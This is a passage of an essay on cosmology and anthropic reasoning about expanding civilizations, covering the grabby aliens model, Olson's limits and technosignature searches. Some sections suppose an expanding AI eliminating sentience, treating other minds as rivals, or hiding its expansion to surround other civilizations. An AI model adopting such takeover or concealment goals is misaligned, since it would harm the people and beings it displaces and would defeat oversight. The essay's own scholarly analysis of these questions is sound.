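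Barta's problem doesn't arise under SIA. An AI's minds presumably know that they are not humans on an untouched planet, so they are not in our situation, and SIA doesn't count them for or against anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reaches very different conclusions under SIA and SSA. SIA makes it highly likely that other expanders exist and that their light will reach Earth within a few billion years. SSA, applied to all observers in intelligent civilizations, gives more weight to our being alone.

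Another possible answer is that expanders have few minds or none. Barta considers automated engineering projects that spread without inhabitants, but doubts that they would stay empty, because even a tiny rate of reproduction over such vast regions would produce more observers than all the young civilizations combined. This doubt is reasonable for a civilization of living beings that want descendants, but weaker for an AI, which might have no use for additional minds or might see them as potential rivals.

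In *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, Lorec suspects that most civilizations, early in their history, accidentally create a "mesa-optimizer" (a system that developed its own goals during training), which then removes all sentience. Barta also considers expanders that behave intelligently but are not conscious. Even if the AI is conscious, it is unclear how to count observers, since a single mind that spans a galaxy might be one observer or trillions. If it is one, the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far easily outnumber it.

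Someone who uses SSA with a broad reference class can therefore explain why we are not among an AI's minds by supposing either that expanding AIs are very rare or that they contain very few observers. The argument gives us no way to choose between these explanations. If expanding AIs are mindless, they could be common without making our position among observers unusual, and evidence against them would have to come from the untouched state of our planet and sky.

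## What does humanity's date of arrival say about waves elsewhere?

Even if our survival is not evidence, we can still learn something from when we arose. As the objector in the 2012 LessWrong thread noted, if expanders were common, little untouched space would remain 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, so most human-stage civilizations would have arisen much earlier. Early and late civilizations alike would have needed untouched space to arise, so that need doesn't explain why we would be among the last.

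Suppose that expanders could appear from the beginning and that matter had always controlled how fast space expands. Under a scaling rule from Kipping, expanders that were 100 times as common would then fill half the universe in a tenth of the time. If human-stage civilizations also became 100 times as common, about ten times as many would arise before the universe was half full, but hardly any would arise as late as we did.

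### A limit on catastrophes that travel at light speed

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) is the earliest paper discussed here to quantify this. The catastrophes it considers range from asteroid impacts to annihilation by hostile robots that colonize space. Tegmark and Bostrom accept that we can't infer from our survival how often such catastrophes happen, because even if the typical region of space were sterilized every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves on a planet that had been lucky so far.

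For most items on the list, they can get around this by looking at things whose destruction would not have harmed us. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. If something were destroying space at less than the speed of light, we would also see dark spheres that had not reached us yet. But a bubble of decaying vacuum grows at the speed of light, so we could not see one before it reached us.

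For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date when Earth formed. They start with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each point in cosmic history, based on simulations that include the build-up of heavy elements and the effects of nearby supernovae. If a catastrophe strikes a given region once every τ years on average, the chance that the region is intact at time t is e^(−t/τ). Observers who evolve t₂ years after their planet formed at time t₁ need their region to last until t₁ + t₂, which has a probability of

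e^(−t₁/τ) × e^(−t₂/τ)

The second factor is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels out and we don't need to know how long observers take to evolve. Multiplying the number of planets formed at each time by the first factor gives the formation dates that observers should expect to find.

Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. The lower limit of 2.5 billion years on τ comes from this date, because if τ were smaller, fewer than 5% of observers would live on planets that formed so late. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit is 1.1 billion years.

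That is reassuring about the next few million years on Earth, but it only weakly limits how much of the universe could be gone. If τ is 2.5 billion years, only 0.4% of places would still be intact today. The limit is weak partly because the calculation assumes the danger has been constant since the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom credit Jordi Miralda-Escudé with pointing out that the danger from bubbles would grow over time. If bubbles start at a constant rate in each unit of volume, the number that could have reached a given place grows with the fourth power of time, and the chance of survival becomes e^(−(t/τ)⁴). Survival then goes from likely to very unlikely over a much shorter period, so a late arrival date is more informative. Expanding AIs would follow much the same pattern.

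The physicist Adrian Kent thinks the basic argument is wrong. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he points out that if catastrophes destroy existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years doesn't depend on when it formed. We could then learn nothing about the rate from Earth's formation date. The first factor belongs in the calculation only if a catastrophe also stops habitable planets from forming in the same place later, which asteroids don't do. Kent adds that hostile robots would presumably rather colonize existing planets than wait aeons in case a new one formed.

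Kent's objection holds for asteroids but not for vacuum decay or an expansionary AI. An AI that keeps control of a region and uses its matter can prevent new civilizations without waiting for new planets to form, so a late formation date is evidence against expanders being common.

### Olson's limit on how common expanders are

Olson applies the same idea directly to expanders. Let g(t) be the share of the universe that is still untouched at time t. If human-stage civilizations follow the same time weight F(t) as expanders, the arrival date of a random human-stage civilization in untouched space has the probability density

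p(t) = g(t)F(t) / ∫ g(t′)F(t′) dt′

The integral runs over all of cosmic history, including the future. The rate at which human-stage civilizations arise appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The rate at which expanders arise still affects the result because it determines how quickly g falls.

The table shows how unusual our date of arrival would be for different numbers of expanders, using Olson's simplified weight for Sun-like stars. Its first column, αv³s, is the average number of expanders that would have reached a typical place by now.

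| Average number of arrivals | Share of the universe filled today | Share of human-stage civilizations that arise today or later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 2 | 86% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0003% |

Without expanders, humanity would fall close to the middle of the order in which human-stage civilizations arise. If expanders had filled 99.3% of the universe, only about one such civilization in 1,400 would arise as late as we did.

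Any cutoff in this table is partly a matter of taste. Olson picks the threshold rate, αv³s = 1, the appearance rate at which untouched space would be disappearing fastest today. At that rate, expanders would have filled 63% of the universe, and humanity would be among the last 7% to 10% of human-stage civilizations to arise, depending on the choice of F. Olson calls this a reasonable limit, though not a particularly strong one.

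At this limit, the average number of expanders we could see is simply 1/v³ − 1:

| Speed v | Expected number of visible expanders | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 3% |

Our arrival date limits only how full the universe is, and therefore the product αv³. A few fast expanders would give the same product as eight times as many moving half as fast, so we can't tell from our date which the universe contains. Fast expanders could have filled most of the universe without making our date or our empty sky very surprising.

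But expanders could not have filled nearly all of the universe. The defender in the 2012 LessWrong thread avoided this conclusion by taking our place in cosmic history as given. If our date could have been different, it makes a rate ten times the threshold about 4,000 times less likely relative to no expanders. Counting our survival directly gives a factor of 22,000, so both kinds of evidence count strongly against very common expanders. At the threshold rate itself, our date favors a universe without expanders by a factor of only 1.1.

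The limit is also only a maximum. Olson estimates how likely α is to be near it, using an extremely spread-out prior (uniform in the logarithm of the logarithm of α). If fronts move at half the speed of light, this gives a roughly 3% to 10% chance that α is within a factor of ten of the limit.

All of this assumes that we might have arisen too late. But if civilizations can also arise around red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars that live for trillions of years, we seem to have arisen much too early. Olson's alternative weight for red dwarfs stays level for another ten trillion years. With that weight and no expanders, only about one in 2,000 human-stage civilizations would have arisen by now.

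### Hard steps and the grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues use our apparent earliness as evidence *for* expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby". By definition, grabby civilizations spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stay there unless another grabby civilization pushes them out. The model doesn't depend on whether the expanders are AIs.

It relies on a theory that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Suppose that life has to pass through several steps to reach our stage, such as the origin of cells, and that some of them are "hard". A hard step would on average take much longer than the planet stays habitable, so a planet gets through all of them only with great luck. If there are n hard steps and the planet is habitable for a time T, its chance of success is proportional to

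Tⁿ

If a civilization takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. Hanson and colleagues note that the same mathematics describes cancer, in which a cell must acquire several rare mutations, typically six or seven in humans. The risk of cancer grows as a power of age.

If hard steps are real, most civilizations should arise late and on long-lived planets. About 95% of stars live longer than the Sun, some of them about 2,000 times as long. Hanson and colleagues combine the power law with estimates of when habitable stars form to estimate how early we are. With six hard steps, we would be among the first 11% of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years and small stars are no worse for life than large ones,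 we would be among the first 1% for every number of steps and history of star formation they use.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humanity seems early because civilizations have a deadline for arising. If expanders will soon fill the universe, they will leave no untouched planets for the civilizations that would otherwise have arisen over the next trillions of years. Our date is then ordinary among the civilizations that do arise in untouched space.

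The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues fit each to a different observation:

- **The power n** determines how steeply the chance of an expander rises with time. Carter's theory predicts that on a planet that succeeds, each hard step takes about T/(n + 1) on average, and so does the time left over at the end. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in all, with 1.1 billion still to go, which suggests 3.9 hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5. After adjusting for the difference between one planet and a whole galaxy, they use 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.
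- **The timescale k** determines how common expanders are. They treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which expanders originate, because humanity has some chance of starting one within the next ten million years. It doesn't matter whether we actually do. A person on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.
- **The speed s** comes from the empty sky. If expanders were slow and had filled much of the universe, we would probably see some.

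With these values, expanders control 40% to 50% of the universe today. Each will end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they could meet another expander in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that we are more likely than not to see no expanders if they travel faster than about 75% of the speed of light (0.75c). Olson's formula gives nearly the same threshold. If expanders have filled 45% of the universe, an observer in the unfilled part has an even chance of seeing none when they expand at 0.77c. That chance is 1.5% at 0.5c, 44% at 0.75c, 80% at 0.9c and 98% at 0.99c.

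This argument gives good evidence against slow expanders, provided that expanders are as common as the model assumes, but much weaker evidence about how close to the speed of light they get. An empty sky favors 0.99 of light speed over 0.75 by a factor of only about two, and the near-light-speed reply works well only at 0.97 or more. The argument also assumes that we would notice an expander's territory. Hanson and colleagues say that if the changes are too subtle to notice, our not having seen any no longer constrains the speed, and they suggest looking for faint circular borders between regions.

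The model also has consequences for civilizations that never expand. For a given rate at which expanders appear, the more common human-stage civilizations are, the smaller the share q of them that expand. Hanson and colleagues find that, with their middle value for n and fronts moving at the speed of light, q would have to be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilization to have existed in our galaxy so far. For us to expect one there now, q would have to be below one in ten million, even if such civilizations typically last a million years.

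### Are we really early?

How early our date looks depends on whether hard steps are real and whether small stars are good places for life. Either alone can make us look early, but giving up one would weaken the puzzle and the evidence for expanders. Hanson and colleagues argue that ruling out small stars means assuming that advanced life can arise only in much the way it did on Earth. For example, many planets are covered by oceans, and most of the usual worries about red dwarfs hardly apply to life under water. That is a good reason not to dismiss red dwarfs, but it doesn't show that civilizations arise around them.

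Tristan Cook replicated the model while allowing for uncertainty about these assumptions. Cook gives prior probabilities to eight quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and the speed of expansion. Cook then updates them on humanity's date of arrival, Earth's habitable lifetime and the absence of visible aliens.

SIA makes other expanders almost certain, but under SSA Cook is about 85% confident that there are none in our future light cone (all the places and times that a signal sent today could reach). Expanders would make our date of arrival less unusual, but it would also be less unusual, even without expanders, if no planet stays habitable for much longer than Earth. If Cook instead treats it as certain that planets around long-lived stars can produce civilizations, SSA also favors expanders.

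Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues may have erred in how they use the time Earth has left. Hanson praises the replication and responds to that charge in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Even if Hanson is right, the evidence for expanders still depends on how confident we are that red dwarfs have habitable planets.

The hard steps are also in dispute. Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues have since criticized it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). Carter's argument treats the pace of evolution as independent of the Sun's lifetime. It would then be a coincidence for evolution and the Sun's lifetime both to take billions of years, unless evolution usually takes far longer. Mills and colleagues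 reject the idea that only luck could have set the pace, because the environment may have held evolution back until conditions were right. Large animals need oxygen, for instance, and there was little in the air for most of Earth's history. On this view, something like humans was a more predictable result of evolution than Carter believed, although Mills and colleagues do not claim that our species was inevitable.

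Hanson and colleagues' model can include delays, which shorten the time available for the hard steps. But if delays account for most of Earth's history, there may be few hard steps or none. Extra time would then add little to a planet's chance of producing a civilization. We could still look early if red dwarf planets kept producing civilizations for trillions of years, but the power law would no longer make us look so early.

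Doubts about hard steps weaken Olson's limit much less, because it needs only a rough history of when civilizations could have arisen. Kipping thinks the criticism has reduced the impact of the grabby aliens model. He assumes a constant rate per galaxy instead, and still finds that the universe fills very quickly once expanders arise above a certain rate. If Mills and colleagues are right, we may even learn more about expanders from the limit. Human-stage civilizations would probably be more common, so the share of them that expands would have to be smaller to keep α within the limit.

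### Can anyone be typical in time?

Tegmark and Bostrom, Olson, and Hanson and colleagues all assume that we should not find ourselves at a very unusual date. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, deny that this assumption has a clear meaning. They were criticizing a 2017 argument by Olson and an older one by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, but their objection also applies to the grabby aliens model, which appeared later.

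They accept that we can be typical in space. On large scales, the universe looks much the same everywhere, so we can compare our surroundings with the average over a large volume. But it changes over time. If the future is infinite, the average rate of star formation over all time is zero, because stars will eventually stop forming. Any period with star formation, including ours, is then atypical. In a sample of 61 nearby spiral galaxies, most would use up their gas in less than 3 billion years at their present rate of star formation, although some red dwarfs will keep shining for 10 trillion years.

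We also know little about what will happen in that time, especially if advanced civilizations rebuild their surroundings. Ćirković and Balbi compare assuming that our epoch is typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score is probably representative. But they accept that we could reasonably compare ourselves with others in a limited period, such as the era of star formation, if we knew how the conditions for life change over that period.

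Olson's limit comes close to meeting that requirement. It ranks us among civilizations that arise in untouched space, without averaging anything over an infinite future. At the threshold rate, expanders would take more than 99% of the universe within about four billion years from now, so events after that hardly affect the ranking. Olson's two simplified weights give similar results even though they differ greatly in the far future. One declines to zero about 12 billion years from now and puts humanity among the last 8.4%, while the other stays level for trillions of years and puts humanity among the last 10.4%. The ranking depends more on how habitable the universe was in the past, which astronomers can study.

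The objection applies much more strongly to the claim that we are early. To make that claim, we have to compare ourselves with the civilizations that would have arisen over trillions of years if nothing had stopped them, so we need to know what red dwarf planets will be like over hundreds of times the universe's current age. Our date of arrival is therefore better evidence that expanders are not extremely common than that they exist.

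Ćirković and Balbi also mention a more general argument, by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, that we can't reject a theory merely because it predicts that we are atypical. Anyone who accepts this must also give up Olson's limit, which depends on our reluctance to believe that we are among the last fraction of a percent. Someone who rejects all arguments from typicality would need another reason, such as our survival, to think that expanders haven't taken almost everything.

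### Would a half-filled universe be a coincidence?

The estimates of 40% to 50% and 63% both put us in the middle of a transition from an empty universe to a full one. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) argues that we should be suspicious of such intermediate values. It borrows an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone tries to dissolve an unknown chemical in many beakers of water. We would expect the chemical to dissolve in nearly all of the beakers or almost none, because it would dissolve in half of them only if the conditions in the room happened to be right at the threshold for dissolving.

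Kipping and Lewis apply this to the share of places that technological life occupies. If r is the rate at which it appears in an empty place divided by the rate at which it dies out in an occupied one, the share settles at

r / (1 + r)

The share is between 10% and 90% only if r is between 1/9 and 9. Since we know almost nothing about r, we might spread our uncertainty evenly over 20 powers of ten, from 10^−10 to 10^10. An intermediate share would then have a probability of less than 10%, and a wider range would lower that probability. Kipping and Lewis think that a nearly full universe conflicts with what we see around us, which leaves a nearly empty one as the most likely.

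They consider two ways expansion could change this. First, a civilization might still be spreading, so the share has not settled yet. They reply that even slow probes would fill a galaxy in less than a billion years, so our living during that period would be another coincidence. Second, the universe could already be nearly full, as it eventually is in the grabby aliens model, and we could have arisen in one of the places no front has reached. They consider this possible because we could not have arisen anywhere else.

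The coincidence of timing is less troubling for the whole universe than for a single galaxy. In Olson's model, the universe takes about 4.4 billion years to go from 10% to 90% full at the threshold rate. About half of all human-stage civilizations in untouched space arise during that time, so it would not be surprising if humanity were one of them.

The coincidence in the appearance rate is harder to explain away, because α is unlikely to be close to the threshold if it could have had almost any value. Kipping points out that the 2024 argument doesn't apply directly here, because in that argument a full universe is crowded with observers, whereas a universe full of expanders would have hardly any like us. This makes a nearly full universe less plausible but doesn't count against a nearly empty one.

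Two main arguments still support expecting a rate near the threshold. The argument by Hanson and colleagues depends on our being early. The other uses SIA, which favors a universe about 63% full if human-stage civilizations and expanders become more common together. Someone who rejects both arguments can still conclude from our date that the rate at which expanders appear is not much above the threshold, but has no particular reason to think it is anywhere near the threshold.

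## What does an empty sky tell us about fast waves?

An empty sky is weak evidence about how fast expanders travel unless we have a reason to think they are common. If they are common, the empty sky suggests that their fronts are fast, because slow fronts would be visible from almost everywhere. Hanson and colleagues make this argument after using the date when humanity appeared to estimate that expanders have filled nearly half of the universe.

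The figures below assume that we live in untouched space. If we are sure that light from an average of one expander has had time to reach a typical place, an empty sky favors fronts at 0.99 of light speed over fronts at 0.5 by a factor of 2.3. If there is only a one in ten chance that expanders are that common, and otherwise there are none, the factor drops to 1.06, because without expanders the sky would be empty whatever speed their fronts would have had.

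SIA gives us a reason to expect expanders to be fairly common, but it also lowers our estimate of their speed. An empty sky can at most raise that estimate back to where it was, so SIA doesn't rescue the inference from an empty sky to fast waves.

### How many expanders should we expect to see?

In 2020, Olson used SIA to estimate the appearance rate α and, from that, the chance that we can see an expander. To represent almost complete ignorance of α, the prior gives equal weight to every power of ten, so its probability density is proportional to 1/α.

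SIA multiplies this by the number of civilizations in our situation. Before anyone has searched the sky, those are the human-stage civilizations that arise now in untouched space, and their number is proportional to

α × exp(−αv³s)

The first factor assumes that a fixed share of civilizations like ours expand, and the second is the untouched share of space. The α cancels the 1/α, which leaves

p(α) = v³s × exp(−αv³s)

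The average of this distribution is 1/(v³s), the threshold rate at which a typical place would have had one arrival by now. For a given α, the chance of seeing at least one expander is 1 − exp(−α(1 − v³)s). Averaging over p(α) gives

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − v³

The expected number of visible expanders is 1/v³ − 1. Since s cancels out, this number doesn't depend on when planets formed or how the universe expanded.

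We can see why the result is so simple by imagining that α rises from zero until an expander first reaches us. The value of α at which this happens has the same distribution as SIA's estimate of α. Before α reaches that value, an expander may already have appeared in the part of our past light cone from which we could see it without having been displaced. That part makes up 1 − v³ of the cone, so the first expander in the cone has a 1 − v³ chance of appearing there.

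This equals the visible shell's share of the volume that light has reached, so it falls from 88% at half the speed of light to 3% at 0.99. At a tenth of light speed, we should expect to see 999 of them. (At much lower speeds the formula breaks down, because it would require expanders to appear faster than planets form.)

Olson finds this simplicity suspicious. The estimate of α always spans about three powers of ten, even if we start with a range of 10^122 powers of ten, as one published estimate of the uncertainty does. SIA therefore supplies nearly all the information, which Olson compares to the presumptuous philosopher's certainty. Even after a perfect search that finds nothing, SIA would have us expect expanders to eventually take about 95% of the universe if they travel at half the speed of light, and more than 99% if they travel at 90% of it.

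The prediction also would not follow if expanders hardly changed the galaxies they occupy, hid until late in cosmic history, or could not cross between galaxies. Olson finds none of these possibilities especially compelling and would rather give up SIA.

### Why SIA favors slow fronts

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, treat the speed as unknown too. They allow any prior beliefs about v and about q, the share of human-stage civilizations that go on to expand. For the rate γ at which human-stage civilizations arise, they again give equal weight to every power of ten. Since α = γq, the number of civilizations in our situation is proportional to

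γ × exp(−γqv³s)

Averaging over γ leaves a factor of 1/(qv³). Under SIA, we therefore divide our confidence in each speed v by v³ and in each value of q by q, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1.

Slower fronts leave more space untouched, so human-stage civilizations can be more common before expanders crowd them out to the same extent. If these civilizations are equally likely to expand in both cases, they can be 729 times as common with fronts moving at 0.1 of light speed as with fronts moving at 0.9.

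Olson and Ord imagine someone who hears two equally convincing lectures, one on the insurmountable difficulties of fast space travel and the other on the vast powers of a mature civilization. The listener leaves thinking that v = 0.1 and v = 0.9 are equally likely. After applying SIA, the listener should be 99.9% sure that v = 0.1.

The shift is much smaller when both speeds are high. Someone who starts out equally confident in 0.8 and 0.99 of light speed ends up 65% confident in 0.8. SIA is therefore a strong argument against near-light speed only for someone who already takes very low speed limits seriously.

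Now suppose a survey looks for expanders and finds none. Let f be the *detection fraction*, the share of expanders visible in principle that the survey would have noticed. The chance of finding none is exp(−fγq(1 − v³)s). Including this and averaging over γ again changes our confidence in each speed from P(v) to something proportional to

P(v) / (v³ + f(1 − v³))

If f is zero, the survey was useless and the factor is still 1/v³. If f is 1, the denominator is 1 at every speed and we return to our original beliefs. For the listener at the lectures, f is 0.1, so the denominator is about 0.101 for the slow speed and 0.756 for the fast one. The slow speed is then about 7.5 times as likely as the fast one, which gives it a probability of 88%.

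| Detection fraction f | Confidence in 0.1 rather than 0.9 | Confidence in 0.5 rather than 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 64% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

(Both columns start from equal confidence in the two speeds.)

So a search that finds nothing makes fast fronts more likely than SIA predicted before the search, but even a perfect search doesn't make them more likely than we thought before using SIA. In the denominator, the v³ term represents expanders that would have displaced us, which we could not have failed to notice. The other term represents expanders that we could have seen but that would not have reached us, and an imperfect search misses some of these. Unless our searches are perfect, slow expanders are therefore easier to reconcile with our situation than fast ones.

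Hanson and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they hold the filled share constant, so slower fronts mean more expanders in the sky. Olson and Ord leave it open, so a universe with slow fronts can also be emptier.

The search doesn't change the estimate of q. What we see depends on the product γq, and because γ could have almost any value, it can offset any change in q. The only event in the paper that restores the original beliefs about q is humanity itself beginning to expand. This has probability q, which cancels the factor of 1/q.

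This argument works only if we are uncertain about γ. Someone certain that expanders are too rare to have filled a noticeable part of the universe would not change their estimates of q or v, because there would be plenty of untouched space at every speed. In Olson and Ord's example, where speeds go down to 0.1 and q goes down to one in 10,000, the range for γ has to run from well below 0.001 to well above 10,000 civilizations per Gly³ per Gyr.

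### Breakthrough Starshot as a test

Olson and Ord think we could soon test their prediction about speed. Breakthrough Starshot aims to send tiny probes to the nearest stars at 20% of light speed. If SIA is right, they expect the project to run into frustrating, unforeseen difficulties, which would be a sign that this speed is already close to the practical limit for any civilization, at least for long missions. If the project instead succeeded easily and showed how to build much faster craft, that would count against either SIA or their model of the universe.

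The test has no result yet. In 2026, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* still described Starshot as technically uncertain.

We would learn little if Starshot failed, because a first attempt on a human budget could easily fail, perhaps just for lack of money, even if a mature civilization could reach 0.99 of light speed. We would learn more if it succeeded, since that would rule out a limit of 0.1 of light speed for small probes. But Starshot's probes are not meant to stop, and an expanding AI's probes would have to. Reaching 0.2 also wouldn't help us choose between 0.5 and 0.99, which is the choice that matters most for the near-light-speed reply.

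### How far have searches reached?

Olson and Ord leave open how large f is for the astronomical data we already have. To estimate it, we need to know what kinds of engineering astronomers could have recognized, and from how far away.

In 1999, James Annis looked for galaxies that were dimmer than their other properties predicted, as they would be if something were absorbing their starlight. Later searches mostly looked for the waste heat this would produce. Griffith and colleagues used the infrared telescope WISE to examine about 100,000 galaxies, some thousand times as many as Annis. They found none that was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation, and only 50 bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than half. Because natural dust can produce the same glow, this method can't easily test for much smaller fractions.

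*Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021) compared galaxies' infrared and radio brightness. Star formation tends to raise both, while waste heat from a civilisation would raise only the infrared. None of the 16,334 galaxies with full infrared data showed clear signs of engineering.

Huang and colleagues instead calculated the most waste heat each galaxy could be emitting, by counting all of its light in the relevant infrared bands as potentially artificial. For a typical galaxy in their sample, the upper limit on room-temperature waste heat was 1.8% of the Milky Way's starlight. This method can set limits but can't pick out a suspicious galaxy.

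Curtis and colleagues can do that because they model each galaxy's natural light. They tested their method by adding artificial waste heat, at ten different strengths, to the data for all 129 galaxies. In old elliptical galaxies with little dust, they detected it half the time once it reached 4% to 5% of the starlight. In spiral galaxies, it had to reach about 20%. With only the data that wide surveys provide, the threshold rose to more than 15% for ellipticals and 25% to 30% for spirals.

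An AI might prefer to run much colder than room temperature. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki points out that an engine gets more work from the same starlight if it gives off its waste heat at a lower temperature. Warm Dyson swarms suit beings that want to live in them, but they are less practical around the brightest stars, since a habitable swarm around a red giant could need as much mass as the star itself. The cold screens that Lacki searched for would be made of artificial dust spread through a whole galaxy, about one degree warmer than the cosmic microwave background. The Planck satellite mapped the sky at the right wavelengths to show such screens.

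| Search | Sample | Smallest engineering it could find | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | 100,000 galaxies | 50% to 85% of starlight | Galaxies large enough in the sky for WISE to resolve |
| *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations* | 16,334 galaxies | A clear infrared excess, with no stated percentage | 2.7 billion light-years |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 galaxies | About 20% of a Milky Way's starlight, for the limit on how many galaxies have it | Typically 280 million light-years |
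| Curtis and colleagues | 129 galaxies | 4–5% in quiet ellipticals, 20% in spirals | Nearby galaxies |
| Lacki | 3 million galaxies and tens of thousands of clusters | All of the starlight, behind a very cold screen | 2.3 billion light-years for a galaxy like ours, about 11 billion for a cluster |

None of these searches found an engineered galaxy.

The best-known recent candidates are single stars in the Milky Way. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues searched a sample of 5 million stars and singled out seven small, dim ones that give off more infrared light than expected. A separate search the same year produced 54 candidates, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025).

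Follow-up observations weakened the case for the seven. Astronomers found radio sources close to several of them, which suggested that there were distant galaxies behind them. For most of the seven, the infrared light also comes from a slightly different position than the visible light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed two of the stars with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the extra infrared came from a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from the star in the sky, too close for WISE to separate the two. They think similar galaxies could explain all seven.

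Even a real Dyson swarm around one of those stars would hardly affect f, because almost all of the expanders we might see are in other galaxies, most of them billions of light-years away.

### A rough value for f

A survey of nearby galaxies can detect an expander only if the expander's near edge appears within the survey's range. During the warning time, a wave's near edge appears to move toward us at a steady rate, so at a random moment in that time it is equally likely to appear anywhere between its starting point and us. A survey that reaches 280 million light-years therefore has a 5.6% chance of detecting a wave that started 5 billion light-years away.

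The chance is smaller for slow waves. At a tenth of light speed, few fronts have had time to come that close, so most of the ones we could see are still near their starting points. With Olson's simplified history of when expanders arise, the values of f come out roughly as follows:

| Distance the survey reaches | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 | v = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million light-years | 0.3% | 2.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
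| 2.3 billion light-years | 16% | 30% | 42% | 45% |

These figures hold if the survey covers the whole sky and would recognize every converted galaxy within its reach, and if galaxies change as soon as the probes arrive.

If expanders give off a lot of warm waste heat, the first row roughly describes Huang and colleagues' search. By that estimate, we would have missed about 95% of visible fast expanders and more than 99% of very slow ones. If we put these values into Olson and Ord's formula, the listener from the lectures is still 99.5% sure of the slow speed, so searches for warm waste heat have barely affected the argument so far. A search for warm waste heat that reached 2.3 billion light-years and found nothing would lower the listener's confidence to about 84%.

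Olson's and Lacki's results together imply that f could already be close to 1 for very cold engineering, because an expander's territory would contain many galaxy clusters, and Lacki's limit on clusters reaches farther than the oldest expanders in Olson's model. But Lacki's limit covers only AIs that hide entire clusters behind cold screens. Lacki concludes that galaxy-scale societies are so rare that they basically do not exist in the observable universe. That is too strong, because the search would have missed many less complete forms of engineering.

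Astronomers might also have noticed a converted region by accident, since it could cover hundreds of square degrees, but they could easily have mistaken the cause. When Curtis and colleagues added waste heat to their data and fitted it with a model that didn't include any, the extra infrared looked like a hidden black hole or a burst of new stars. One such galaxy would attract little attention. Thousands of neighboring galaxies with the same extra infrared should look suspicious, but only if someone mapped them together.

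Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their method to about 10 million galaxies. Machine learning could cut the computing time for each galaxy from days to a fraction of a second. This speedup would help them detect faint waste heat as well as cover more galaxies. Distance would still limit the search. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that any civilization we detected in a distant galaxy must have arisen early.

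### What if expanders hide?

The estimates of f assume that expanders don't try to hide. *Hidden universal expansion*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason they might. An expander has little to fear from a young civilization, but one that saw the front coming could build ships and flee, and over billions of years its descendants might become dangerous. The expander could prevent this by leaving stars alone until it has surrounded everyone in the area.

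The post suggests delaying Dyson swarms by years or decades, but that delay would be far too short at cosmic distances. To hide completely from someone in its path, an expander has to delay all visible changes by the full warning time. At 0.99 of light speed, a 30-year delay hides a front that started up to about 3,000 light-years away. A front that started a billion light-years away would need a delay of about 10 million years at that speed, and a billion years at half the speed of light.

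A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so the fast expander would give up only about 0.1% of the star's energy by hiding, and the slow one 10%. Fast expanders are already the hardest to see, and hiding could make them invisible with little loss of energy. But it is a much less attractive explanation for why we don't see slow ones.

Commenters doubted that anyone would bother to hide. A civilization that cares about space would be trying to expand anyway, so a warning might not change what it does. One commenter thought that expanders at the frontier would be too busy racing each other for territory, and that hiding would make more sense deep inside that territory. Hiding also doesn't weaken the evidence from our own existence, since it doesn't reduce displacement.

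### Quiet expansion

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev proposes a different kind of expansion, one that takes very little and so has little to hide. It begins once a civilization has AI-run industry that can maintain and extend itself away from its home planet. From then on, sending probes to other stars is a cheap form of insurance. They could carry knowledge, genetic material and the means to start again if disaster strikes at home. Ivliev argues that this is worthwhile whenever

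pV > c

where p is the probability of a disaster that would otherwise end the civilization, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of the probes.

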